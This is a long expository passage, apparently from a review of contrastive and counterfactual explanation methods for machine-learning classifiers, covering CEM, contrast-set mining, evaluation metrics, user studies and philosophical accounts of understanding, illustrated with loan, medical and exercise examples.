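Then a and b are also independent standard normal variables, and they determine the same images. Both descriptions have variances of 1 and a covariance of 0, so DIP-VAE's penalties are zero for each. But changing a alone changes both the size and position of the object.

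Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many alternative sets of factors produce the same data, with every new factor depending on every old one. A method can't identify the real set from the data alone, without further assumptions about both the data and the model. The theorem doesn't rule out that real images have enough structure for reasonable assumptions to work.

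Experiments by Locatello and colleagues suggest that existing methods can't be relied on to separate the true factors in a dataset. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets whose true factors were known, using six methods that included both versions of DIP-VAE. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without using the true factors. The main version of DIP-VAE kept its average outputs uncorrelated, as intended. But an analyst who runs it twice may get two different sets of factors and have no way to choose between them except by looking at the images.

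### How two groups differ

Contrast-set mining treats one group as the fact and another as the foil. It searches for combinations of attribute values that are much more common in one group than in the other. For example, it might find that 60% of refused applicants have a missed payment and high debt, compared with 10% of approved applicants.

STUCCO, an algorithm by Stephen Bay and Michael Pazzani, starts with no conditions and adds them in a fixed order so it never checks the same combination twice. For each combination, it calculates the share of each group that fits and runs a chi-squared test to see whether chance could explain the difference. It reports a combination if the difference is statistically significant and larger than a minimum set by the user. It stops adding conditions to a combination when no further additions could meet both criteria.

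A related algorithm, TAR3, looks for a short rule that raises the share of one desirable class. On data about more than 500 homes in Boston, 21% of the homes were in the highest of four quality classes. Among homes with 6.7 to 9.78 rooms in areas with 12.6 to 16 pupils per teacher, the share was 97%. This difference doesn't show that adding a room would move a home into the highest class. Searches like these can also turn up coincidences. At a 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 meaningless combinations would pass by chance, so a long search needs a stricter threshold.

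ProtoDash's measure of mismatch can also describe a shift between two datasets. The function with the largest gap in averages between them is proportional, at each example, to that example's average similarity to one dataset minus its average similarity to the other. Suppose next year's file has three renters and seven homeowners. A renter's average similarity to the file falls from 0.68 to 0.44, and a homeowner's rises from 0.52 to 0.76. If the same two prototypes are kept and their weights recalculated, the renter's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the homeowner's rises from 0.4 to 0.7, which a manager can read as a move towards homeowners.

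Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested a version of this with handwritten digits. From a fixed set of 1,500 images, they chose 200 prototypes to represent each of several other sets, each with a larger share of one digit than the last. When a set contained only that digit, almost all of the prototypes were images of it.

They also searched a retailer's regular customers for those who best represented the members of its loyalty scheme. Of the 100 with the highest weights, 83 joined the scheme the following year, a high rate given that the team knew of only 9,878 regular customers who had joined in 2016, out of roughly 80 million customers in the data. But the prototypes as a group were in the top 1% of regular customers for visits and the top 2% for spending, so a simple list of the most active customers might also have done well. The prototypes identify regular customers who resemble members,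 whereas a contrastive explanation would show how members differ from everyone else.

Language models can describe the difference between two sets of texts or images. In one method, a model suggests descriptions based on samples from both sets, and a second model checks each description on examples the first has not seen. For example, "mentions a late delivery" might fit 40% of this month's complaints and 10% of last month's. This is a contrast set whose condition nobody had to define in advance. Without the check, a fluent description might fit only the samples that prompted it. Even with the check, the percentages are only as accurate as the second model's judgments.

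### Adding up explanations of single decisions

The credit tutorial suggests another way to find general patterns in single decisions. A bank could collect the pertinent positives of its approved applicants to learn which features matter for approval. It could also collect the pertinent negatives of its refused applicants to learn which changes would alter their results, including changes to unimportant features that people could use to game the system. The 2018 brain-scan experiment did something similar with ten people.

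A lender's classifier accepts anyone who has a guarantor or owns a house. In one town, 90 accepted applicants own a house, 10 have a guarantor, and nobody has both. With "no" as the base value, 90% of the pertinent positives are "house". In another town the numbers are reversed, and 90% are "guarantor". The classifier is the same in both towns and treats the two features alike, so the difference comes entirely from the applicants.

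Dividing each feature's tally by the number of people who have that feature solves this problem. In both towns, owning a house explains the acceptance of every homeowner, and having a guarantor explains the acceptance of everyone who has one. If some people had both, CEM would return one or the other, and the tally would partly depend on how its search chose between them.

Pertinent negatives have a different problem, which comes from CEM's rule that they can only add. In the lender's three-feature classifier, a thousand dollars of income and a thousand dollars of debt have equal and opposite effects on the approval score. But with zeros as base values, every refused applicant's pertinent negative is extra income, so the bank would find income in all of its explanations and debt in none, whoever applied. The tally would also miss any applicant who could game the system by lowering a value,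 for example by moving a credit card balance elsewhere for a month.

An aggregate of CEM's explanations therefore describes how a model behaves on a particular group of applicants, within the limits of what CEM can find. A bank can separate the effects of the model, the applicants and CEM itself by changing one at a time. For example, if it uses the same CEM settings to explain the same applicants' results under two models, any difference in the tallies comes from the models.

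Contrast-set mining offers a check that doesn't depend on base values. The bank can look for combinations of attribute values that separate the applicants its model approves from those it refuses, then for combinations that separate the people who repaid from those who did not. A combination that appears only in the first comparison suggests that the model relies on a pattern that has little to do with repayment.

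## Tests of contrastive explanations on models and on people

A bank that gives applicants contrastive explanations would want to know whether the explanations are true of its classifier, whether they stay similar when an application barely changes, and whether people learn from them. Explanations can pass one of these tests and fail another. The explanation "your income is too low", given to every refused applicant, would be stable and easy to understand but wrong for anyone refused because of missed payments.

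### Faithfulness and monotonicity

CEM checks the class of every explanation before returning it, so a second check adds no information. AI Explainability 360 offers two other tests, faithfulness and monotonicity, which evaluate the importance scores an explanation assigns to features.

As Arya and colleagues describe it, the faithfulness test resets the most important feature to its base value, records the classifier's probability for the original class, and restores the feature. It then does the same for each of the other features. If θ is the list of importance scores and p is the list of recorded probabilities, the result is

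φ = −ρ(θ, p),

where ρ is Pearson's correlation. The best possible result is 1, and the worst is −1.

Suppose a classifier calculates the probability of flu as

0.1 + 0.5 × cough + 0.2 × fever + 0.1 × headache.

A patient with all three symptoms has a probability of 0.9. Resetting the cough lowers it to 0.4, resetting the fever to 0.7, and resetting the headache to 0.8. An explanation that scores the three symptoms 5, 2 and 1 gets a φ of 1. Swapping the scores for cough and fever lowers φ to −0.04.

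The monotonicity test starts with every feature at its base value and restores those with positive scores one at a time, from the least important to the most important. If pⱼ is the probability after restoring j features, the explanation passes when

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₖ.

For the flu patient, the correct explanation gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The explanation with the swapped scores gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, so it passes too. When every feature raises the probability, any order passes, so the test can't detect a wrong ranking. The test can also fail a correct explanation if features interact. For example, a fever without a cough might point to another illness, so restoring the fever first would lower the probability of flu. Arya and colleagues expect a steady rise only when features contribute independently.

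*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) lists two different metrics called monotonicity, so monotonicity results from different papers may not be comparable. A low φ for CEM may result from the formula the toolkit uses to calculate importance scores rather than from CEM itself.

### Features that are sufficient together

Resetting one feature at a time gives misleading results when features can replace each other. In the earlier example of a lender that requires any two of three documents, the classifier might give a 0.9 probability of approval to anyone with at least two documents and 0.1 to everyone else, and add 0.05 for having a landline. An applicant with all three documents and a landline would then have a probability of 0.95. Resetting any one document changes nothing, because the other two are enough. Resetting the landline lowers the probability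 to 0.90, so only the landline matters by the faithfulness test.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a more general principle behind such tests: changing a set of features with more total importance should have a larger effect on the output. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) applies this principle to random sets of features. For a set B, let x_B be the input with the features in B reset. The test calculates the correlation, across many sets of the same size, between

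Σ θᵢ for the features i in B, and f(x) − f(x_B),

where f is the classifier's output. The table compares both tests for the lender, giving a score of 1 to each feature that an explanation lists and 0 to the rest. The last column uses all six possible pairs.

| Features the explanation lists | Resetting one at a time | Resetting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the documents | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| All three documents | −1 | 1 |
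| The landline | 1 | −1 |

Resetting pairs reverses the verdict only because this lender requires two documents. If any one document were enough, resetting two would still leave the applicant with one, and the test would need to reset all three. Even with the right set size, the test scores all three documents higher than the two that CEM would return as a pertinent positive. CEM leaves out the third because two are sufficient, and a correlation with importance scores penalises it for this.

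*GANMEX* (2020) reports a similar disagreement between tests on real data. On handwritten digits, one gradient-based method scored 1.42 and another, expected gradients, scored 1.26 in a test of the cumulative effect of changing many pixels. On faithfulness, which changes single pixels, the first method scored 0.28 and expected gradients scored 0.41, so a developer could pick either method as the better one, depending on the test chosen.

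A more suitable test of a pertinent positive is how often it holds for other people. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) proposes two measures of this kind. Sufficiency is how often inputs that fit an explanation receive the same class, and consistency is how often inputs with the same explanation do. Sufficiency works like an anchor's precision, so it depends on the data as well as the explanation.

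A different limitation of consistency is that nobody can verify it when there are too many different explanations. CEM can easily cause this problem by returning fractional values. If one patient's explanation is a cough of 0.73 and another's is 0.74, there may be no two patients with the same explanation to compare.

### Comparisons with other methods

Benchmarks for contrastive methods commonly measure validity (whether the class changes as intended), sparsity (how few features change), realism and run time. CEM's design favours validity and sparsity, but realism is harder to achieve.

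On Fashion-MNIST, Luss and colleagues found that CEM usually changed the class by altering a few pixels, so the picture looked almost the same to a person. In one example, it made the network classify a sneaker as a sandal for no visible reason. CEM-MAF, their method for adding named attributes, turned the sneaker into an ankle boot by adding a heel and more fabric. CEM would score better here on a benchmark that counts changed pixels, and CEM-MAF on one that measures realism. The evidence is thin because it consists of six illustrated examples from CEM-MAF's own developers. CEM-MAF's realism also requires extra computing time, because its search for a pertinent negative runs for 9,000 rounds, each using an image generator as well as the classifier.

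Luss and colleagues also tested CEM-MAF's pertinent positives with a measure similar to monotonicity. They added the chosen parts of an image in order of importance and compared the ranking of the classifier's scores with the expected ranking. A perfect result is −1. Each row of results covers at least 100 images.

| Images | CEM-MAF | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | −0.73 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
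| Faces | −0.57 | −0.41 | 0.11 |
| Clothes | −0.50 | −0.47 | 0.19 |
| Shoes | −0.41 | −0.58 | −0.27 |

CEM-MAF did best on the colour photographs. Its lead over LIME on clothes was smaller than the reported margins of error, and LIME did better on shoes. The methods also selected very different amounts of each image, so the correlations measure rankings of different lengths.

### Small changes to the input

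Neither of AI Explainability 360's two metrics measures stability. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* describes several that do. If e(x) is the explanation for an input x, the local Lipschitz estimate is the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

for inputs x′ close to x. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a small distance of x, and avg-sensitivity is the average change. Both use random samples of nearby inputs.

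A correct explanation can score poorly on all of these measures. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income above 55 or savings above 20, both in thousands of dollars. One applicant has an income of 45 and savings of 10.1. The smallest addition that would get her approved is just over 9.9 in savings. Another applicant has an income of 45.1 and savings of 10, so his smallest addition is just over 9.9 in income. Their applications differ by about 0.14, but their explanations differ by 14, so the Lipschitz estimate is at least 99.

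Both explanations are true and minimal. They differ because the lender offers two routes to approval and the method reports only the shorter one. Reporting both routes would remove most of the instability. With a two-class linear classifier and zeros as base values, CEM's exact solution can't jump like this, because the function it minimizes has a single lowest point that moves gradually with the input. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, and a dishonest lender can train a model to exploit the jumps.

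A stability score is most useful when another test has already established that the explanations are true. If two nearly identical applicants get different explanations, a developer can then check whether each is correct. The developer should change how many explanations the bank gives if both are correct, and fix the search that produced them if one is wrong.

### What people think they understand

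Experts judged CEM's explanations of invoices, and people rated CEM-MAF's explanations of faces, but neither group had to show that it had learned anything about the classifier.

Luss and colleagues considered asking people to predict the classifier's output, but expected this to favour methods that show more of the image. They also rejected a decision task, because people can recognise a smile without help. The concern about prediction is reasonable for pertinent positives, which are pieces of a picture. It applies less to pertinent negatives, which people saw described in words and rated highest, so a prediction test of pertinent negatives would have been especially informative.

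High ratings are a poor substitute for testing how well people understand a system. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) measured understanding both by asking people how well they understood a system and by testing them. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) reported in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* that how well people thought they understood the system did not correlate with any objective measure of their performance.

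In a study by van der Waa and colleagues, participants imagined helping a patient with type 1 diabetes while a fictitious program advised a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. One group saw contrastive rules, which gave the threshold separating the two kinds of advice, such as 17 minutes of planned exercise. Another group saw contrastive examples, and a control group saw only the advice. After 18 practice cases, everyone had to predict the program's advice in 30 new cases and identify the factor behind it.

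Kuhl and colleagues report that people given rules identified the relevant factors better than people given examples or no explanation. Rules also gave people a stronger sense of understanding the program than no explanation did. But the study tests a favourable version of contrastive explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so there was no risk of an algorithm returning a strange or unhelpful one, and with only two kinds of advice, there was no risk of choosing the wrong foil.

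Earlier work suggests that people may learn more from other explanations than from the contrastive ones they ask for. Lim and Dey found that users often ask "why not?", but van der Waa and colleagues cite another study by Lim's team in which rules improved understanding most when they explained why a system did something, rather than why it didn't do something else.

Some of the benefits may also depend on the task. Kuhl and colleagues cite work by Dodge and colleagues in which counterfactuals exposed biased classifiers more clearly than feature importance or a description of the data did. They also cite a finding by Lage and colleagues that people took longer to answer counterfactual questions. Slower answers matter less to an auditor looking for discrimination than to a loan officer with a queue of applications.

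### Feeding aliens

Kuhl and colleagues designed an online game so that players could not rely on prior knowledge. Players run a zoo for small aliens called shubs and choose which plants to feed them. The pack grows on a good diet and shrinks on a bad one. At regular intervals, some players see their past choices together with a counterfactual, a different selection of plants that would have produced a better result. A control group gets no explanations.

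Players who received counterfactuals fed their shubs better and rated the game's usability more highly. Unlike in the insulin study, a program computed these counterfactuals from a trained model. But the players were trying to learn which diets work, so they could succeed without knowing why the model made any particular prediction.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) also used the game, to compare two kinds of counterfactual. One group saw the closest counterfactual that would improve the result, and the other saw the closest one that was also plausible given the training data. The first group did better. This is a reason for caution about methods like CEM, which uses an autoencoder to make its results more realistic, but the finding may not carry over to familiar subjects. A novice zookeeper in the game can't tell a normal diet from an absurd one, but a loan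 applicant would notice advice to have more satisfactory accounts than accounts in total.

The better players had learned to act on the pattern, but they couldn't say any more clearly than the others which plants mattered. Close to 90% of the players in both groups agreed that the explanations were understandable and well presented. Neither a survey alone nor a test that only asked players to name the important plants would have shown the difference between the groups.

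### Decisions with help and without it

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, by Buçinca and colleagues, tested whether the choice of foil matters, and measured people's decisions separately from the skill they kept afterwards. Like the experiments on insulin and aliens, it did not test pertinent positives or negatives.

Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests Pilates, while a model trained on other people's answers predicts that many would choose resistance training. For each aspect, the program multiplies how well each exercise suits Natalie by the aspect's weight, then subtracts one result from the other. The language model GPT-4 turns these differences into a short explanation that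 resistance training may build more muscle but Pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would list everything in favour of Pilates, including the points on which the two exercises are equal.

The analysis covered 628 American adults in five groups. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without AI support, then another five alone. The AI was correct about 71% of the time. The table shows how often people followed its advice when it was wrong, and how many of the final five questions they answered correctly, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

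| Group | Followed wrong advice | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | no advice given | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 59% | 43% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with a likely choice than from an ordinary explanation. The gain was modest for a short session: eight percentage points, which is about a third of a standard deviation, or less than half a question out of five. The final questions came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% with AI support. They don't mention applying the same rule to the group without AI, so the gains over that group may look larger than they were.

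The evidence that the foil has to be good is weaker. People who saw a likely foil learned more than people who saw a random one, but the difference was marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually a reasonable option. A random medical treatment would be a much worse foil.

The group that chose first and then saw a contrast with its own choice didn't learn significantly more than the group with ordinary explanations, although the theory of fact and foil would predict that people learn most when the foil is the answer they had in mind. This may be partly because the group saw fewer contrasts. When someone's choice matched the AI's, there was nothing to contrast, so they got an ordinary explanation.

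While people had AI support, the kind of explanation made almost no difference to their accuracy. They got 58% right with ordinary explanations, 56% with a predicted foil and 57% with their own choice as the foil, compared with around 30% without AI. But when the AI was wrong, people with its support got only 14% right, compared with 29% for people without it. Contrastive explanations did not prevent this. One likely reason is that the predicted foil was an even worse choice whenever the AI was wrong, so the comparison made the wrong advice look good.

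If a bank's explanations always defended its classifier's decisions, they could persuade people to accept wrong ones. Van der Waa and colleagues designed a second insulin experiment to detect this kind of persuasion. The correct rule was to lower the dose for more than 17 minutes of exercise, but the program used a threshold of 20, so its advice was wrong for someone who planned to exercise for 18. The researchers measured separately how often people copied the advice and how often they made the correct decision. A test in which the system is always right can't distinguish the two, because someone who copies every answer gets a perfect score.

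In the exercise task, the group that saw its own choices criticised felt less competent and less in control than the group with predicted foils, although the two groups learned about equally well. Among everyone who had AI support, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. People who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less.

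## Whether such an explanation gives understanding of why the decision was reached

People in the exercise experiment could feel competent without having learned much, so a refused applicant may also be wrong when she feels she understands why she was refused. To judge whether she does, we need to know what understanding is, which researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have not settled. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) reports broad agreement that understanding is the goal of explanation, but little knowledge of what forms it takes or how to measure it.

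### Knowing why and understanding why

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) describes a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming but has never thought about how. He knows why the planet is warming but doesn't understand why, because he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. On this account, understanding why something happened means grasping what it depended on and being able to say what would happen in other cases. Some people can answer more of these what-if questions than others, so understanding comes in degrees.

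The refused loan applicant could ask what-if questions about three different things.

| What she may want to understand | A what-if question about it |
|---|---|
| The classifier's input-output behaviour | What would it have predicted for a debt of 14 instead of 30? |
| The computation inside the classifier | What would it have predicted if an engineer had removed part of it? |
| The facts that make the decision right or wrong | Would she have repaid the loan? |

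The first two kinds of question can be answered completely from the lender's three formulas. The formulas don't help with the third, because a formula that takes off five points for each missed payment doesn't show that people who miss payments are less likely to repay.

### The argument that pertinent negatives explain

The case for contrastive explanations is short:

1. To explain a decision is to state what it depended on.
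2. A pertinent negative states something that the decision truly depended on.
3. So a pertinent negative explains the decision.

CEM has an advantage over LIME on the second premise. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the classifier near the input, and the imitation can be wrong. CEM runs the changed input through the classifier itself. If adding sputum changes the diagnosis from flu to pneumonia, that is a fact about the classifier, not an approximation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that supporters of counterfactual explanations defend them similarly, saying they can't be false because they come from the model.

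However, CEM doesn't verify everything its explanation implies. Páez points out that the answer to "why flu rather than pneumonia?" has to be a fact, such as the absence of sputum, whereas "with sputum, it would have been pneumonia" is a hypothetical statement. CEM establishes this kind of hypothetical statement. When only one feature changes, the fact follows easily. When several change, as they did for applicant 1272 in the credit tutorial, it doesn't follow that each change mattered, because CEM's search doesn't rule out that two of the three increases would have been enough for approval.

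### Decisions with reasons to spare

The lender that accepts anyone who has a guarantor or owns a house is a problem for the first premise. When an applicant has both, the decision doesn't depend on either one alone. If an explanation had to name a single feature that the decision depended on, nothing could explain her acceptance, even though the rule is simple and fully known.

One way to repair the premise is to let a decision depend on features jointly, so that her acceptance depended on having the house, the guarantor or both. The other is to ask what the decision would have depended on in a different situation. Without the house, her acceptance would have depended on the guarantor. A pertinent positive gives the second kind of answer, because it blanks out the house.

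The formal contrastive explanation gives the applicant more understanding than the pertinent positive because it covers more what-if questions. She could lose the guarantor, the house or both. From the pertinent positive {guarantor}, she learns only that she could lose the house and still be accepted. The formal contrastive explanation {guarantor, house} means that the lender would refuse her only if she lost both, so it covers all three cases.

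So a version of the first premise still holds, but it doesn't help with pertinent negatives here, because this applicant has none. The argument applies only to decisions that adding something would have changed.

### True at one point and misleading nearby

Suppose an applicant with one year in her job faces the model that Barocas and colleagues imagined, which favours two to four years but not five or more. She is told, correctly, that two years would have got her approved, but she will probably conclude that longer is better and predict approval for someone with six years.

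A single counterfactual shows for certain how the classifier treats one changed input. If the method also guarantees that no smaller change would alter the class, the reader knows the outcome of every smaller change too. An exact nearest counterfactual therefore gives a modest understanding of the region around the applicant. CEM has no such guarantee, and its pertinent negative for applicant 1272 changed the input more than necessary, so that explanation is reliable only for the changed input itself.

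Páez argues more generally that nobody can understand one decision without some understanding of the whole model, just as nobody could answer the question about the volcano without knowing something about how the atmosphere works. Philosophers call this objectual understanding, a grasp of a system and how its parts depend on each other. Páez grants that some tools let people change an input and see the new prediction, but he doesn't count this as genuine counterfactual reasoning, because it produces only generalisations from a few cases.

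Páez finds support in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), by Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, who had earlier proposed counterfactual explanations for refused applicants. In passages he quotes, they argue that an approximate model of a classifier can offer more information than an explanation of one decision, because people can use it to answer many what-if questions. This works only if they know where the approximation is accurate; otherwise, it may mislead them.

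Páez is right about single explanations but too critical of trial and error. Scientists learn what an outcome depends on largely by changing things and watching what happens, and a classifier is unusually easy to experiment on because it returns an output for every query. Eleven queries, one for each number of years in the job from zero to ten, would reveal the window between two and four years. But 23 features with ten values each give 10²³ possible applications, so people also need some knowledge of the model's structure. For example, if they know that the approval score never falls as income rises, they can infer from one approval that the same application would be approved at any higher income.

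Páez proposes using a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that approximates the classifier as faithfully as possible and comes with a clear statement of its limits. A person could use it to answer far more questions than a pertinent negative can, but some of the answers would be wrong. A bank could use the tree to predict what would happen in a new case, then check the prediction by running the classifier.

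### Useful simplifications and harmful ones

An explanation can be partly false and still be useful. The ideal gas law is based on the false assumption that gas molecules don't interact. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, and leaving them out makes the relation easier to see. Philosophers call a deliberate distortion like this an idealisation.

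According to Sullivan, the philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that methods such as LIME can be idealisations of this kind, because they simplify the classifier, mark the features that made a difference and focus on one causal pattern. If he is right, critics must do more than show that an explanation departs from how the classifier works. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) reports no consensus on whether only true explanations can give understanding of AI systems, but the gas law makes it hard to insist on strict truth. Fleisher's defence also suits pertinent positives, which treat every other feature as absent.

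Sullivan agrees that idealisations can give understanding, but objects that Fleisher shows only what these methods aim at, not whether they succeed. A good idealisation of this kind distorts only what makes no difference. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption reduced computing time, but it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the model's developers later removed it.

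CEM only lets a pertinent negative add to the input, a rule uncomfortably similar to the Dutch assumption. With zeros as base values, a pertinent negative can raise the applicant's income but cannot lower her debt. CEM therefore attributes her missed approval to her income and never to her debt, even though her debt made just as much difference.

Sullivan proposes several tests for separating good idealisations from bad ones. One is elimination, which requires that removing any combination of the features an explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged. If X is the full set of features, I the supposedly irrelevant ones and b the classifier, the test is

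b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y ⊂ I.

Sullivan knew of no experimental test that captures this. CEM's check of a pertinent positive comes close, but it covers only the removal of all the other features at once. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income plus savings exceeds their debt by more than 20, and removing a feature sets it to zero. An applicant has an income of 25, savings of 30 and a debt of 30. If features must keep their full values, her income alone is a pertinent positive, because 25 is more than 20.

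| Features removed | Income + savings − debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Savings and debt | 25 | approve |
| Debt | 55 | approve |
| Savings | −5 | refuse |

The explanation implies that her savings are irrelevant, but they are the only reason her debt didn't lead to a rejection. An abductive explanation passes the elimination test by definition, but someone has to run the test on a pertinent positive. Applicant 9's explanation kept three of 23 features in full, which leaves 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of the other 20 to remove. The tutorial's small network could process them quickly.

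The same simplification can also be good for one purpose and bad for another. Developers can safely leave the side effects of a raise out of an explanation of the classifier, but not out of advice to the applicant. Sullivan therefore wants developers to decide first whether an explanation is about the model or about what a person can achieve in the world, and to tell the person which it is.

Sullivan also suggests using several imperfect methods together, as chemists do with two incompatible models of chemical bonds. This is sensible for an engineer checking a model, but a customer who receives three conflicting explanations may understand less than before. Sullivan admits that nobody has worked out how to weigh them against each other.

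### Two networks with the same answers

A contrastive explanation can be accurate about inputs and outputs without revealing anything about the computation between them. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, illustrates the difference with two programs that compute factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One keeps a running product as it counts, while the other works out the factorial of the next smaller number before doing each multiplication. They give the same answers, and a climate scientist whose model contains a factorial has no reason to care which one it uses.

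The same can happen inside a classifier. Suppose a lender approves a couple if the larger of their two incomes is above 50, and two small networks compute this in different ways:

- Network A takes the first income and adds max(second − first, 0).
- Network B takes the second income and adds max(first − second, 0).

For incomes of 40 and 55, network A computes 40 + 15 and network B computes 55 + 0. Both get 55 and approve the loan. They agree for every other couple too, so their pertinent positives and negatives are the same. CEM's access to the gradients doesn't help tell the networks apart, because a gradient measures how the output changes with the input, and their outputs are identical. The exception is a couple with equal incomes, where the gradient isn't defined. AI Explainability 360 classes CEM as a white-box method, but it still explains the input-output behaviour.

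Knowing the internals would let people predict what happens when someone alters the network. If an engineer deletes the unit that computes the maximum, network A returns 40 and refuses the couple, while network B returns 55 and still approves them. Knowing the internals would also show that the network always uses the larger income. A pertinent negative for one couple gives only an example of this rule, and other rules could produce the same example.

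The contrastive explanation would be the same for both networks, because the same additions would reverse this couple's result. The advice that follows from those additions would also be the same. If the couple wants to know only which changes would matter, details about the networks' internals would distract them.

Páez would find this standard too low. He thinks that people who settle for knowing a model's input-output behaviour are trusting it like an oracle, and that they can't tell whether it has learned a lasting pattern or one that holds only in past data. He adds that when a model makes a harmful mistake, its past accuracy doesn't help decide who is to blame. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, however, suggests that this functional understanding might be enough for most users in many cases.

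The two networks show that inspecting a network's internals isn't enough to settle Páez's worry about lasting patterns. An engineer who knew every weight in both would know that they use the larger income, but not whether the larger income will still predict repayment next year, which depends on borrowers. Páez's point about blame is stronger, because an investigator may need to know whether a mistake came from the data, the training or a later change to the network, and CEM's output doesn't distinguish these.

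### From the classifier to the world

Suppose a lender's classifier has no information about race but refuses everyone who lives in one district. Each refused applicant gets the same true explanation, that the classifier would have approved them if they had lived elsewhere.

A classifier that refuses a loan to every applicant from one district and accepts all others may refuse racial groups at different rates, depending on where the applicants live. If 90% of black applicants and 10% of white applicants live in the district, those are also the refusal rates. If half of each group lives there, the rates are equal. The classifier and its explanations are the same in both cases, so the explanations can't show whether the refusal rates differ.

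The second premise of the argument still holds, since each refusal did depend on the address. But an applicant who asks why she was refused may want to know whether her race played a part. The answer depends partly on how race has shaped where people live, and no query to the classifier can reveal that. Inspecting the network's internals would not be enough either. An engineer might find a unit that responds strongly to certain addresses, but would need data on the residents to recognise that it tracks race.

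Sullivan (2022) argues that our understanding of the world from an opaque model is limited mainly by weak evidence connecting the model to its subject, which she calls link uncertainty. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. The rules are easy to follow, but they show only how segregation could arise from mild preferences. Later studies of real people provided limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause.

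Sullivan compares this with Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicts 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, and one of its developers said they don't know how it works. In her view, it still shows how it is possible to predict such conditions from medical records. To learn why certain patients develop schizophrenia, we would need evidence that the network relies on real causes and not on quirks of the records. The details of its weights wouldn't provide that evidence.

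One objection is that people must know which features the model relies on before they can look for this evidence. Sullivan largely accepts this, since she asks for a high-level view of what the model uses, but not the details. This makes contrastive explanations useful. If CEM keeps returning the external risk estimate for a bank's applicants, the bank knows to check how well that estimate predicts repayment.

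Many researchers train a network on a natural phenomenon, explain its predictions and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this wouldn't be justified even if the network were always right and the explanation perfectly faithful. Scientists test a network's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and they test an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network, so neither test examines how the phenomenon itself works.

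For example, a network could predict storms perfectly from barometer readings. A faithful explanation of one prediction would be that the needle was low, and a pertinent negative might add that a higher reading would have changed the forecast. Both statements are true of the network, but neither identifies the cause of the storm, which would still have happened if someone had pushed the needle up.

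Oh and Jin apply the same reasoning to accounts of a network's internal circuits. They write that these accounts tell us more than a list of features does, but about the network. The low accuracy of the 2018 brain-scan network was one reason to doubt that CEM's results revealed much about autism. Oh and Jin's argument implies that even a perfect network would not have removed this doubt. Its explanations could suggest hypotheses about the brain, provided that researchers checked them against other evidence.

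The value of knowing only how something could have happened is disputed. Oh and Jin report that the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart think it gives at most a weaker form of understanding. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects to comparing machine-learning models to toy models like Schelling's. She treats machine-learning models instead as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without representing the mechanism behind them. This seems the better comparison for a lender, whose classifier is built to predict repayment rather than to explain why people default.

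### Explanations that people can use

An explanation may be faithful to the classifier and still make no sense to the applicant. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake reviews, describes this as a dilemma. Explanations that stay close to the model can seem arbitrary to the people who receive them, while explanations built around how people think may have little to do with what the model did.

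CEM's autoencoder made pertinent positives easier to read but larger than the classifier needed. A partial solution is to show labelled versions with and without the autoencoder, so that people can see how much of the image is there only to make it easier to read.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) examines how much an explanation could improve a particular decision, rather than whether it gives understanding. The researchers reanalysed two experiments in which an AI system helped people classify text. In the first, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the second, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and most of the explanations added almost nothing to what they could already work out. The researchers conclude that their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment.

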